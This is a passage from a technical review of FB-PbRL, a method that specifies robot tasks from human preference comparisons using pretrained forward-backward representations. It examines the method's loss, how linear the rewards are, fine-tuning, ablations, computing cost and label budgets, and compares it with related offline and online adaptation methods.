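The loss that FB-PbRL minimises replaces the inner product in the derivation with *cosine similarity*, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors and so depends only on the angle between them. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability of a preference can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, however obvious the choice. The maximum is lower for similar clips. For the pair in the worked step, the best possible $z$ gives a probability of only 57%.

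The cap follows from leaving out the temperature, a number that divides the cosines before the exponential. The detailed pseudocode for FB-PbRL includes a temperature, but the loss in the main text doesn't, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. At 0.1, the cap would be almost 100%. In ordinary logistic regression, pairs that the model already predicts confidently stop influencing the fit. Under the cap, even the clearest pair keeps at least 12% of its influence. That might help when some labels are wrong, since no single pair can dominate. The cap also makes the probabilities unrealistic estimates of how consistent the labeller is.

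Using cosines can also change which clip ranks higher. Yang and colleagues argue that the cosine is an inner product here because FB normalises its vectors. That holds for single steps, but the average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. Suppose $z$ is (1, 0) and every step of one clip has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). This clip earns 0.6 per step and has a cosine of 0.6. A second clip spends half its steps at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), so its average embedding is (0.5, 0.5). It earns only 0.5 per step but has a cosine of 0.71, so it ranks below the first clip by summed reward and above it by cosine. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward therefore motivates the method but describes it only approximately.

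### How nearly linear the rewards are

Everything so far depends on step 1, the assumption that the wanted reward is a weighted sum of the components of $B$. To test this, Yang and colleagues computed the true benchmark reward of 10,000 recorded transitions and fitted these rewards by linear regression on the frozen features. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058 across 16 tasks. They conclude that the features cover the structure of the tasks, and they call the recovery of the maze rewards near-perfect.

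A mean squared error is hard to interpret without the variance of the reward, which is the error from always predicting the average. The smallest error, 0.0004, is for reaching the bottom right corner of the maze, where the recordings contain very few steps. If 4 of the 10,000 sampled transitions earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, the variance would also be 0.0004, and always predicting the average would do just as well as the regression. The test-time variant had its lowest score on this task.

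The largest error is for a cheetah walking forwards. The rewards in these benchmarks lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25, and the features explain at most 77% of the variance on this task. If the rewards were spread evenly over the range, the variance would be 0.083 and the features would explain only 31%. The published errors are compatible with a good linear fit on many tasks, but they don't establish one. Dividing each error by the variance of the reward would have shown how good the fit is.

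Even a small error relative to the variance would not guarantee a good policy. Tu, Chiang and colleagues studied task vectors fitted to true rewards by least squares, again with every network frozen. When the best states are rare, the regression is accurate on the many mediocre states but can rank some poor states above the best ones, which leads the selected policy to the wrong states. They prove that the loss in return is bounded by the product of the largest reward error and the difference between the states that the selected policy and the best policy visit. The selected policy can therefore be optimal even when the reward is badly fitted, provided it visits the same states as the best policy.

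Their remedy, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it so that the fitted rewards of good states rise above those of poor ones. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate from 41% to 45% with FB, and from 33% to 45% with a newer representation called TD-JEPA. But on one large maze, the rate with FB fell from 52% to 46%. The adjustment mattered most when rewards were sparse. On tasks with a graded reward at every step, staying near the least-squares vector worked best.

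This indirectly supports finding task vectors from preferences, because comparisons carry information about order, which the regression lacked. The analogy is inexact because Tu, Chiang and colleagues used the true reward of every sampled state to sort good states from poor ones, whereas a preference pair ranks only the total rewards of two clips.

Their experiments also show that making the vector longer to improve the linear fit can lower the success rate. With HILP features on a medium-sized maze and a fixed number of reward samples, least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 dimensions, 25% with 200 and 9% with 500. BLS stayed near 80% or above at all three lengths. A longer vector can describe more rewards, but it also leaves more room for error in the fit, and a method that learns from a few hundred comparisons has less data to limit that error than one that learns from rewards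 directly.

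## Fine-tune the pretrained representation for the task

The fourth approach keeps the task vector short but also uses the preference pairs to change the features it weights. Yang and colleagues call this *preference-guided fine-tuning*, and it produces the fine-tuned variant of FB-PbRL.

### The case against frozen networks

Pretraining has to prepare the networks for every task, so the learner trains on task vectors from a broad distribution. Yang and colleagues argue that the vector found from preferences can lie far from the vectors used in pretraining. This is plausible because the walker's task space has 100 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly at right angles. Even the closest of a million random vectors is typically more than 60 degrees from a given target. The policy for that target therefore depends heavily on how well the networks generalise from quite different tasks.

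Half of the practice vectors are embeddings of recorded states, so the networks have had more training near those embeddings. But nothing makes the search end near them, as the earlier example with two similar clips showed.

Yang and colleagues' evidence is a plot for the walking task. They projected the segment embeddings into two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualisation method, and the vector from the frozen search lay apart from the segments. This is weak evidence because t-SNE keeps neighbours together but distorts long distances, and the plot covers only one task.

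The pretrained networks may also be inaccurate because FB training can struggle to converge. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* reports this problem even on small teaching examples, where the paper's one-step version reached errors 100,000 times smaller. The paper recommends that version as a starting point for fine-tuning with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Other researchers attribute more of the problem to how the vector is chosen. Tu, Chiang and colleagues improved frozen policies by changing only that step. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the pretrained policies fixed, but lets the agent act and collect true rewards while it searches for a better vector. One of the paper's methods, LoLA, samples several vectors around the current one and runs the policy for each over a limited number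 of steps. It scores each run by adding the rewards collected to the pretrained networks' estimate of later rewards, then moves towards the vectors that scored best. Across 64 tasks and four kinds of pretrained model, the paper's methods improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. The frozen networks therefore already contained better policies than the usual calculation had selected.

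An offline learner can't search this way, because it can't try out a vector and observe the result. But it can use the recordings to train the policy for the vector it has found, as FB-PbRL does.

### The fine-tuning loop

Starting from the pretrained networks and an initial vector $z^*$, FB-PbRL repeats these steps a million times:

1. Draw 1,024 transitions from the offline dataset, and update $F$ and $B$ with the measure loss and the orthonormality loss. Pretraining used many different task vectors here, but fine-tuning uses only the current $z^*$.
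2. Draw 256 preference pairs, average $B$ over each segment, and compute the preference loss. Use it to update both $B$ and $z^*$, with a weight of $\alpha = 100$ on the update to $B$. A tie enters the loss twice, once in each order, which favours giving both segments the same score.
3. Update the policy so that it outputs actions with a high $F(s,a,z^*)^\top z^*$.
4. Rescale $z^*$ to length $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for the walker.

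The measure loss keeps the embeddings consistent with how the walker moves. With the preference loss alone, $B$ could place two almost identical postures far apart because one appeared in a preferred clip and the other in a rejected one. The product of $F$ and $B$ would then stop predicting future visits, and $F^\top z^*$, which the policy maximises, would no longer estimate a return.

The orthonormality loss prevents the embeddings from collapsing onto a single line. The easiest way to satisfy the preference loss is to place every good state at $z^*$ and every bad one at $-z^*$. If this happened for the walker, with $z^*$ along the first axis and every embedding of length 10, $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ would have 100 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so its squared distance from the identity would be $99^2 + 99 = 9{,}900$. As in the test-time search, the orthonormality loss also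 lets $z^*$ serve as both the task vector and the reward weights.

### How the embeddings of segments move

In the worked step of the test-time search, $z$ was (1, 0), the preferred clip's embedding was (0.8, 0.6), and the rejected clip's was (0.6, 0.8). The predicted chance of the observed answer started at 55% and couldn't exceed 57% with $B$ frozen.

Fine-tuning can also move the clips' embeddings. The gradient moves the preferred clip's embedding in the direction of $z$ and the rejected clip's embedding in the opposite direction, each by 0.45 times the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the embeddings move to (1.025, 0.6) and (0.375, 0.8). Rescaling them to length 1 gives roughly (0.86, 0.51) and (0.42, 0.91), and the predicted chance rises to 61%. In the real method, the update changes the weights of $B$, so it also moves the embeddings of similar states elsewhere in the recordings.

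A second plot from Yang and colleagues, for the walking task, shows that true returns vary more smoothly across the embedding space after fine-tuning and that $z^*$ lies among the segments. They conclude that $z^*$ is now more likely to be "in-distribution". This is partly because the loss pulls preferred segments towards $z^*$. More importantly, $F$ and the policy have now trained on $z^*$ for a million steps, which would help even if the embeddings had not moved.

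Fine-tuning protects less against overfitting than the test-time search did. That search fitted 100 numbers to the labels, whereas $B$ has roughly 100,000 weights for the walker. Together, $B$ and $z^*$ form a reward network, with $z^*$ as its last layer, that is not much smaller than the separate reward network in the same study. Preventing odd rewards that happen to fit the labels now depends on the pretrained starting point and the other two losses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is also no longer convex.

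None of the four steps keeps the policy near the recorded actions. The policy update favours any action with a high estimated value, which is the weakness IQL was designed to avoid. The locomotion recordings come from an exploration algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states, so they probably contain enough varied actions to limit the damage. Plain FB performed poorly on a task where a robotic hand turns a pen. Yang and colleagues added an imitation term and extra encoders for that task.

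### Which design choices mattered

Yang and colleagues compared their contrastive loss with a margin loss of the kind used in OPPO. The contrastive loss had a higher average return in all three locomotion domains: 762.9 versus 715.5 on the walker, 846.9 versus 753.8 on a four-legged robot, and 621.7 versus 586.5 on the cheetah. The maximum return is about 1,000.

The largest gap was on four-legged walking, where the margin loss scored 752 (standard deviation 95 between runs) and the contrastive loss scored 944 (standard deviation 9). On walker running, the margin loss scored slightly higher, 511 to 504. With the margin loss, a pair stops affecting training once it meets the margin, while the contrastive loss keeps separating the segments. That could explain the difference, but the study reports only one margin, 1.0, and a better-tuned margin might match the contrastive loss.

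The weight of the preference loss, $\alpha$, made less difference. The average score over the four walker tasks was 734 at $\alpha = 10$, 763 at 100 and 738 at 1,000. Yang and colleagues chose 100 because it gave the highest true returns, which someone with only preferences couldn't measure. Lowering the weight of the orthonormality loss from 1 to 0.3 reduced the score on walker walking from 962 to about 899, and raising it to 3 reduced the score to about 891. Both changes had a smaller effect on four-legged walking.

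They also report that every positive weight they tried beat $\alpha = 0$. It is unclear what this comparison shows, because the paper gives two versions of the algorithm. In the detailed version, $\alpha$ applies only to the update of $B$, so setting it to zero would test whether moving the embeddings helps when the learner still finds $z^*$ from the labels. In the shorter version, $\alpha$ also applies to $z^*$, so setting it to zero would remove all information about the task, and a poor result would be expected.

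Segment length gave the least expected result. Yang and colleagues thought that longer clips would help and used 200 steps by default, but this length had the lowest average on the walker:

| Steps per segment | Walk | Stand | Run | Flip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 962 | 980 | 504 | 606 | 763 |
| 100 | 951 | 982 | 497 | 806 | 809 |
| 50 | 937 | 987 | 491 | 665 | 770 |
| 25 | 874 | 978 | 495 | 758 | 776 |

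Nearly all of the default's disadvantage comes from flipping. Its average over the other three tasks is the highest, at 815 compared with 782 for 25-step clips. The default may do worse on flipping because a 200-step clip can mix a good flip with a lot of other movement, and averaging the embeddings makes the two harder to distinguish. But the flipping scores don't rise steadily as clips get shorter, and the figures for shorter clips average only three runs, so some of the variation may be chance. For walking, which repeats the same movement, Yang and colleagues suggest that even short clips contain most of the relevant information, although the score fell at 25 steps.

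### What did not help

The paper also describes several additions that failed, but gives no scores for them. One penalised the distance between $z^*$ and the average embedding of the preferred segments, to keep the vector in a familiar region. It brought no gain and was sometimes too restrictive. Yang and colleagues think that fine-tuning already keeps the vector in a suitable region. The penalty may also have failed to help because $z^*$ holds reward weights, so it need not resemble the embeddings of the preferred segments.

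Yang and colleagues tried to stop $z^*$ from settling too quickly by using the four starting vectors mentioned earlier or by adding Gaussian noise to a single vector. Both changes only slowed convergence. Lowering the learning rate of $z^*$ worked best, and they set it to a tenth of the networks' usual rate.

They also wanted the policy's behaviour to match its vector, so they ran the policy for $z^*$, encoded the resulting trajectories with $B$, and penalised any difference in direction from $z^*$. They dropped the idea because the repeated runs took too long. It also required the agent to act in the environment during training, which offline learning does not allow.

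### Fine-tuning a policy that already works

Preferences can also correct a policy that already performs the task. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy trained to imitate high-reward recordings, including dangerous ones, then uses 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories to make it safer without reducing its skill. All training is offline.

PREFINE adapts Direct Preference Optimization, which normally compares two responses to the same prompt. Recordings of a robot rarely contain two actions taken in exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore takes a state and its action from a recording and samples a second action from the current policy. If the recording is safe, its action counts as the preferred one, $a^+$, and the sampled action as the rejected one, $a^-$. The loss is then

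$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right]\right) - \lambda \log \pi(a^+|s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original policy. The last term makes the policy imitate the safe recordings. For unsafe recordings, PREFINE reverses the roles of the two actions and leaves out the imitation term.

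The method assumes, without checking, that the sampled action is worse than the recorded one if the recording is safe, and better if it is unsafe. Even a safe trajectory can contain risky moments, so some of these comparisons will be wrong. The imitation term limits the harm from these errors. Without it, the policy became safer, but its return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 tasks, and it met the safety limit on 11. On a simulated ant, the cost fell from 8.0 to 0.1 times the limit, with no loss of reward. Over all 12 tasks, the fine-tuned policies kept about 74% of the original reward. Reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41 on one task and from 0.93 to 0.66 on another, so the paper's description of the results as retaining expert-level performance is too generous for several tasks. The labels came from the benchmark's true costs, so the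 study doesn't show how well PREFINE would work with people's judgements. Training took about 1.5 hours on one walker task, compared with more than 10 hours for two earlier safety methods.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) presents BRIDGE, which also starts by imitating recordings but needs the agent to act afterwards. It learns a policy and a set of alternatives close to it from expert demonstrations. It then runs pairs of policies from this set, asks which run is better, and uses the answers to rule out policies that are unlikely to be the best.

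More demonstrations make the set smaller. In theory its radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ demonstrations, so four times as many would halve it. Macuglia and colleagues also bound the regret, here meaning the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds of questions:

$$R_T \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{T \log(1 + T/n)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and some logarithmic factors, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair. For a fixed $T$, the bound approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. This is expected because the proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy. With enough demonstrations, imitation alone would find that policy, and the questions would add little.

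The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. In a small grid world, 10 perfect demonstrations left 99.9% of the candidate policies in the set, and 1,000 left 8%. With a fifth of the expert's actions replaced by random ones, 1,000 demonstrations still left 95%.

In their two continuous-control tests, on a robot arm and a four-legged robot, Macuglia and colleagues made copies of the imitated policy, added random noise to the copies' weights, and used preferences to choose among them, rather than adjusting the policy with gradients. To compare the copies, they ran each one 200 times in the simulator before asking for any preferences. On a real robot, each of those runs would have carried the risk that offline learning is meant to avoid.

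## What fine-tuning adds to test-time specification, and what it costs

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL with frozen and with fine-tuned networks on 16 simulated tasks, four for each of three robots and four for a point robot in a maze (PointMass). For every task, a scripted teacher labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. The maximum return is about 1,000, and each score is the average of five runs. The last column gives scores for the same kind of frozen networks with a task vector computed from true rewards.

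| | Frozen, preferences | Fine-tuned, preferences | Frozen, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| PointMass | 69 | 571 | 399 |

Fine-tuning raised the score on 15 of the 16 tasks and the overall average from 422 to 701. The frozen cheetah average in this table is calculated from the four task scores (208, 161, 666 and 660). The paper prints 344.7, which doesn't match those scores and would make the cheetah gain 277 points instead of 198.

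The gains from fine-tuning are uneven. It added 323 points when the cheetah had to walk backwards but only 42 when it had to run forwards. In the maze, it raised the score for reaching the top left room from 70 to 927, but both variants scored poorly on the bottom right room (12 frozen, 6 fine-tuned).

Fine-tuning also made results more consistent between runs. The standard deviation fell on 13 of the 16 tasks, and for walker walking it fell from 139 to 4. This matters because someone who trains a policy offline often can't test several runs and keep the best one.

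### A poor vector or networks that are too general

The frozen variant's shortfall could come from a poor task vector or from networks too general to contain a good policy for the task. A better search would fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require changing the networks.

The scores with true rewards help to separate these causes. On the walker, true rewards raised the frozen score from 533 to 720, which is 187 of the 230 points that fine-tuning added. In the maze, they account for 329 of 502 points. A large part of the shortfall in both domains therefore seems to come from the vector. On the walking task, the standard deviation was 139 with preferences and 11 with true rewards, which suggests that the pretrained networks can make the walker walk fairly reliably if they get a suitable vector.

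The frozen networks scored slightly higher with preferences than with true rewards on the cheetah, and about 100 points higher on the quadruped. The standard calculation from true rewards therefore didn't provide whatever fine-tuning added on these two robots.

However, the two frozen runs had different supervision. The reward-based calculation used 10,000 recorded steps, each with its true reward. The 2,000 preference pairs could cover up to 800,000 steps, but with only one label for every 400. Preferences may have done better on the quadruped only because they covered a wider sample of the recordings. Their deficit on the walker might also change if both methods used the same steps.

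A second set of fine-tuning runs gives a closer match. For these, Yang and colleagues built the 2,000 pairs from only 400 segments of 25 steps, or 10,000 steps in total. The fine-tuned variant scored 645 on the cheetah, 826 on the quadruped and 501 in the maze, all well above the frozen networks with true rewards. On the walker it scored 699, slightly below the frozen networks' 720. The scripted labels contain less information than the rewards, so on the cheetah and quadruped the main limit is probably the frozen networks or the formula that turns rewards into a vector, rather than the labels.

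The two causes also overlap, because the search uses each segment only through the frozen embedding $B$. In the maze, the frozen search scored 69 with 2,000 pairs, but the score was 571 with the same number of pairs from the same procedure when $B$ could change. The labels evidently contained useful information about the task that the search couldn't extract from the frozen features.

### The missing run

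Yang and colleagues report three of the four combinations of frozen or fine-tuned networks with preferences or true rewards. They did not fine-tune FB with true rewards for the same million steps. If that run scored about 620 on the cheetah, preferences would work as well as rewards, and specialising the networks would explain the gain. If it scored 900, using preference labels would still lower the score by about 280 points after fine-tuning, and collecting better labels might be worthwhile.

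The fine-tuned networks trained for 4 million steps in total and the frozen ones for 3 million, so some of the gain could come from longer training. Another useful control would be to give the frozen networks a further million steps of general pretraining.

The nearest substitute in the paper is FB-BT-FT, which fine-tunes FB with a *learned* reward. It first fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to 2,000 pairs. After a million steps of warm-up, it trains the FB networks for 2 million steps on task vectors computed from that model's scores, and it also uses the learned reward in a loss on the Q-values. It averaged 537 on the cheetah, 601 on the walker and 714 on the quadruped, which is 113, 67 and 51 points above the frozen preference search.

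This result suggests that specialising the networks helps even when the reward is flawed. FB-BT-FT appears to use 3 million steps altogether, the same as the frozen variant's pretraining, so longer training can't explain its lead. But it falls well short of FB-PbRL's fine-tuned scores, and it differs from them in both its loss and its training schedule. It therefore can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the reward model. (The paper's comparison with FB-BT-FT also lists FB-PbRL at 794.5 on the walker, whereas its four task scores in the main results average 763.)

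### Better policies inside a frozen model

Even the scores with true rewards don't show the best that frozen networks can do, because the standard calculation often misses better vectors. Sikchi and colleagues explain part of the reason by splitting the true value of a policy into two terms:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\hat r}(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the weighted sum of the pretrained features that is closest to the true reward $r$. The first term is the value the pretrained networks predict. The second is the value of the remaining reward, $r - \hat r$, which their prediction leaves out.

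Suppose a task gives the walker a reward of 1 for each time step it spends walking and 0 for standing still or lying down, but the features only distinguish upright postures from lying ones. If the walker is walking in half of the upright recorded steps, the closest fit gives every upright step 0.5. With a discount of 0.98, the networks predict a return of 25 both for a policy that always walks and for one that always stands still. The true returns are 50 and 0. The pretrained family may still contain a policy that walks, but the usual calculation cannot rank it above one that stands still.

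In an offline experiment, Sikchi and colleagues froze the pretrained policy network and started from a random vector. They trained a new critic, a network that estimates Q-values, for 3 million steps on the recordings and used it to adjust only the vector. They tested this on the walker, the quadruped and the cheetah, with recordings from the same exploration algorithm that Yang and colleagues used.

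In the first experiment, the critic received only the approximate reward $\hat r$. Searching beyond the original vector improved performance by about 10–15% for two of the pretrained models, HILP and the proto successor measure. This suggests that pretraining had not finished optimising the policy for each vector, since otherwise the original vector would already have selected the best policy for that reward. FB-PbRL's fine-tuning addresses this weakness directly by training on a single vector.

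Giving the critic the true reward improved results further. An offline learner can therefore find some of the better policies without changing the pretrained networks, at least if every recorded step is labeled with its true reward. With preferences, the learner would have only a reward fitted to the comparisons, which would have its own errors.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much less demanding method. Their method, BLS, uses only recorded states and their rewards to adjust the least-squares vector so that good states score above poor ones. It improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, the collection of simulated robots that includes the walker, and on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid.

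These results weaken the case that the cheetah and quadruped need new networks, since a better vector might recover part of their shortfall, though a rough calculation suggests not all of it. When Sikchi and colleagues let the agent practise and searched for better vectors, performance on the four domains rose by 10–30%. A 30% improvement on the frozen scores with true rewards would bring the cheetah to 501 and the quadruped to 730, still below their fine-tuned scores of 622 and 847. The same improvement would take the walker well past its fine-tuned score. The 10–30% range averages over several tasks and pretrained models, so the limits for these robots could be quite different.

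Any frozen model is also theoretically limited in what it can represent. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that an FB model using a vector with too few dimensions must have arbitrarily large errors in the optimal Q-values for some rewards. Making the networks bigger without adding dimensions doesn't remove these errors. Fine-tuning can avoid them in principle by adapting the features to one reward instead of covering them all. But the proof doesn't show that walking or jumping is among the badly represented tasks.

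### Practising with the vector or the weights

Most reward-based adaptation methods, including LoLA and ReLA from Sikchi and colleagues, need the agent to act in the environment. LoLA, which tries several nearby vectors, also needs to reset the simulator to states the agent visited earlier. ReLA trains a small network on new experience to estimate the leftover term in the equation above, then moves the vector towards higher total value.

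The more usual approach is to update every weight in the policy network. In a comparison where every method had 300 episodes of practice, this caused a much larger initial drop in performance than searching over vectors did. On the simulated humanoid, policies updated this way lost their pretrained skills within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. LoLA was the only method that improved steadily on every robot.

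Yang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by updating the weights, but the two studies trained under different conditions. Sikchi and colleagues discarded the original recordings, and most of their weight-updating methods trained a new critic from a small amount of recent experience, so the critic's early errors could ruin a good policy. FB-PbRL keeps all 5 million recorded transitions, starts with the pretrained networks as its critic, and trains for a million steps. The online results show that vector search is safer when an agent must improve within a few hundred episodes, but they are weak evidence about how the approaches compare after long training on recordings.

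Other online methods also leave the pretrained weights unchanged. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) treats the choice among pretrained policies as a bandit problem, in which the agent must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. At each step, the algorithm picks a policy, runs it and observes the reward. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also collects rewards by acting. It keeps track of which reward functions remain plausible and chooses the vector that could earn the most reward under one of them.

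*BFM-Zero* (2025) shows that a new vector can compensate for a change in the robot itself. The experimenters fixed a 4 kg mass to the torso of a real humanoid that had to balance on one leg. With the original vector, the robot lost stability and had a collision within 5 seconds. They searched for a better vector by sampling candidates, scoring them in trial runs and sampling again near the best candidates. With the resulting vector and the same network weights, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

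Two other methods work from recordings alone, as preference learning must in this setting. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses pretrained FB networks to estimate how often a policy would visit each recorded state, relative to how often that state appears in the recordings. It uses these estimates to reweight the recorded rewards when searching for a vector. The search requires no practice in the environment or further network training. Tu, Chiang and colleagues object that the method ties the policy to recorded trajectories that may be poor for the task.

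The second offline method updates the weights. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) starts with a policy that has learned to reach arbitrary goals. When given a particular goal, the method selects relevant experience from the original recordings and trains the policy on it for a few gradient steps. The paper reports significant improvements without new data. This is the closest parallel to FB-PbRL's fine-tuning, and it suggests that specialising a general policy can help in far fewer than a million steps. But the goal is given in advance, so the method doesn't have to infer what people want from comparisons.

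### Hours of computing

Fine-tuning takes much longer than a search over 50 or 100 numbers. Yang and colleagues give computing times in three places, and the figures seem to conflict. They list 18.5 hours of pretraining and 50 hours of fine-tuning in a table for the walker, but about 20 hours and 10 hours in their description of the hardware. In the main text, they report that fine-tuning overtakes the strongest competing method after about one hour.

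The table's 50 hours cover all four walker tasks, which is 12.5 hours per task and close to the 10 hours given elsewhere. Hardware may explain the remaining difference, because the experiments used four kinds of graphics card and the table refers to only one, the RTX 3090.

The one-hour figure is the time taken to pass a competitor, not to finish. At 12.5 hours per million steps, one hour covers only 80,000 steps. The figure also leaves out pretraining, and the competitor is easy to pass, since even the strongest competing method averages 254 on the walker, less than half the frozen variant's score.

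A fine-tuning step takes about twice as long as a pretraining step, probably because the preference loss requires the average embedding of every segment in a batch. With 256 pairs of 200-step segments, $B$ has to process 102,400 extra states at each update. Shorter segments should therefore make each step faster and give people less video to watch.

### From one task to many

Pretraining happens once per robot, but each new task needs its own fine-tuning. The table below extends the walker times to other numbers of tasks, assuming the time per task stays the same. It leaves out the frozen search, which should be brief. The last column shows OPRL as Yang and colleagues ran it, with 24 hours of reward-model training and 20 hours of IQL for the four tasks.

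| Number of tasks | Frozen FB-PbRL | Fine-tuned FB-PbRL | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 hours | 31 hours | 11 hours |
| 4 | 18.5 hours | 68.5 hours | 44 hours |
| 20 | 18.5 hours | 268.5 hours | 220 hours |

Yang and colleagues argue that shared pretraining gives FB-PbRL a distinct advantage over methods that train a new reward model for every task. Their figures support this only for the frozen variant, which takes less time than OPRL from the second task onwards. The fine-tuned variant takes 12.5 hours per task after pretraining, while OPRL takes 11 hours per task in total, so the fine-tuned variant takes longer however many tasks there are. The table may also overstate OPRL's time, because it counts a million steps of IQL and Yang and colleagues saw no improvement after 200,000. The better argument for fine-tuning is that it achieves a much higher score in a similar number of hours.

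Fine-tuning also creates a separate copy of the networks for each task. Sikchi and colleagues list the layers of an FB model whose main dimensions match those of Yang and colleagues' model. For the walker, these layers contain roughly 3.5 million weights in $F$, 0.1 million in $B$ and 2.3 million in the policy. At four bytes per weight, they take up about 23 megabytes. A finished controller needs only the policy and its vector, which take up about 9 megabytes. If the networks are frozen, each extra task adds only the 100 numbers of its vector, or 400 bytes.

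Storing the fine-tuned policies is a minor problem at this size, since 1,000 walker policies would fit in 9 gigabytes. Switching between tasks may be a bigger problem. A frozen controller can switch from walking to standing when it is given a different vector. A policy fine-tuned for walking has trained on a single vector for a million steps and may have lost some of its other skills, so a robot that needs both might have to load two policies. Yang and colleagues report each copy's scores only on the task it was fine-tuned for.

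The storage difference matters more for larger models. *Task Tokens* (2025) describes an intermediate option for MaskedMimic, a pretrained humanoid controller. It freezes the controller and trains a small encoder for each task to supply an additional input. The encoder has about 200,000 weights, compared with 25 million for full fine-tuning. This method scored highly on most tasks, although full fine-tuning did better on the Strike task. It is also an online method, since training each encoder took about 50 million environment steps. FB-PbRL has no equivalent.

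Freezing the networks saves computing time but no human effort, since either variant needs new comparisons for each task. For a single important task, 12.5 hours on one graphics card is little compared with the effort of collecting 2,000 human answers, and fine-tuning gained around 200 points on average across the three robots. With dozens of tasks, a designer could start with the frozen variant and fine-tune only for those where it behaves poorly, though it is difficult to identify them without running the policies.

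## How many comparisons each method needs

FB-PbRL needs new comparisons for every task, and its main experiments used 2,000 per task. In Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, one person labelled 900 comparisons in under an hour, so 2,000 would take a little over two hours at that pace. OPRIDE's main results used only ten comparisons. These numbers are not directly comparable because they don't account for clip length, how often the same clip recurs, or whether an algorithm picked the pairs.

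### Published label budgets

Researchers have tested most methods with several different numbers of comparisons, so the table lists individual tests. If researchers cut two new segments for every pair, there can be twice as many distinct segments as pairs.

| Method and test | Pairs | Steps per segment | Distinct segments | Labeller | Choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE, robot arm and AntMaze | 10 | 50 | up to 20 | scripted | active |
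| Preference Transformer and DPPO, turning a pen | 100 | 100 | up to 200 | people | fixed |
| LiRE's human labels, pressing a button | 200 | 25 | up to 400 | people | fixed |
| FB-PbRL, long segments | 2,000 | 200 | up to 4,000 | scripted | fixed |
| FB-PbRL, short segments | 2,000 | 25 | 400 | scripted | fixed |
| OPRL and CLARIFY, compared with FB-PbRL | 2,000 or more | 200 | depends on queries | scripted | active |
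| CPL, every clip against every other | 3.1 million | 64 | 2,500 | scripted | fixed |

The OPRIDE figures come from Yang and colleagues. The sizes of the two human-labelled datasets come from the FB-PbRL study, which reused them and is by a different group also called Yang and colleagues. It describes 2,000 pairs as the standard benchmark budget. FB-BT-FT had the same budget, but the FB-PbRL group let OPRL and CLARIFY query additional labels, so those two may have had more than 2,000. FB-BT-FT's reward model used code from Uni-RLHF, a platform for collecting human feedback.

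Different studies can give the same method very different numbers of comparison pairs. OPRL had 15 pairs in one of its own maze experiments and at least 2,000 in the FB-PbRL study. That study also gave OPPO 2,000 pairs instead of its original 50,000.

Datasets with the same number of pairs can also differ in how many pairs have a winner. In the FB-PbRL experiments, the scripted teacher declares a tie if the two returns differ by less than 5% of an average segment's return. Rewards in the maze are so sparse that this rule would have made the great majority of pairs ties, so Yang and colleagues had the teacher pick winners there by comparing the returns directly. A person would often be unable to choose between two clips in which the agent wanders far from the goal, so 2,000 scripted maze labels may contain far more information than 2,000 human ones.

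For LiRE, it also matters whether the budget counts answers or training pairs. The FB-PbRL study limited each ranked list to 100 answers, enough to rank 26 clips and produce 325 training pairs. At that rate, 2,000 answers would produce about 6,500 pairs, while 2,000 pairs would take only about 600 answers.

### Two ways to make 2,000 pairs

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on two sets of 2,000 pairs that contain very different amounts of data. The set with long segments covers up to 800,000 recorded steps, or 16% of the offline dataset. The set with short segments covers only 10,000 steps, or 0.2%, and each of its segments appears in about ten pairs.

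The fine-tuned variant averaged 701 over the four domains with the long segments and 668 with the short ones, a drop of only 5% with one-eightieth of the labelled footage. The average fell by 70 points in the maze, 64 on the walker and 21 on the quadruped, but rose by 24 on the cheetah.

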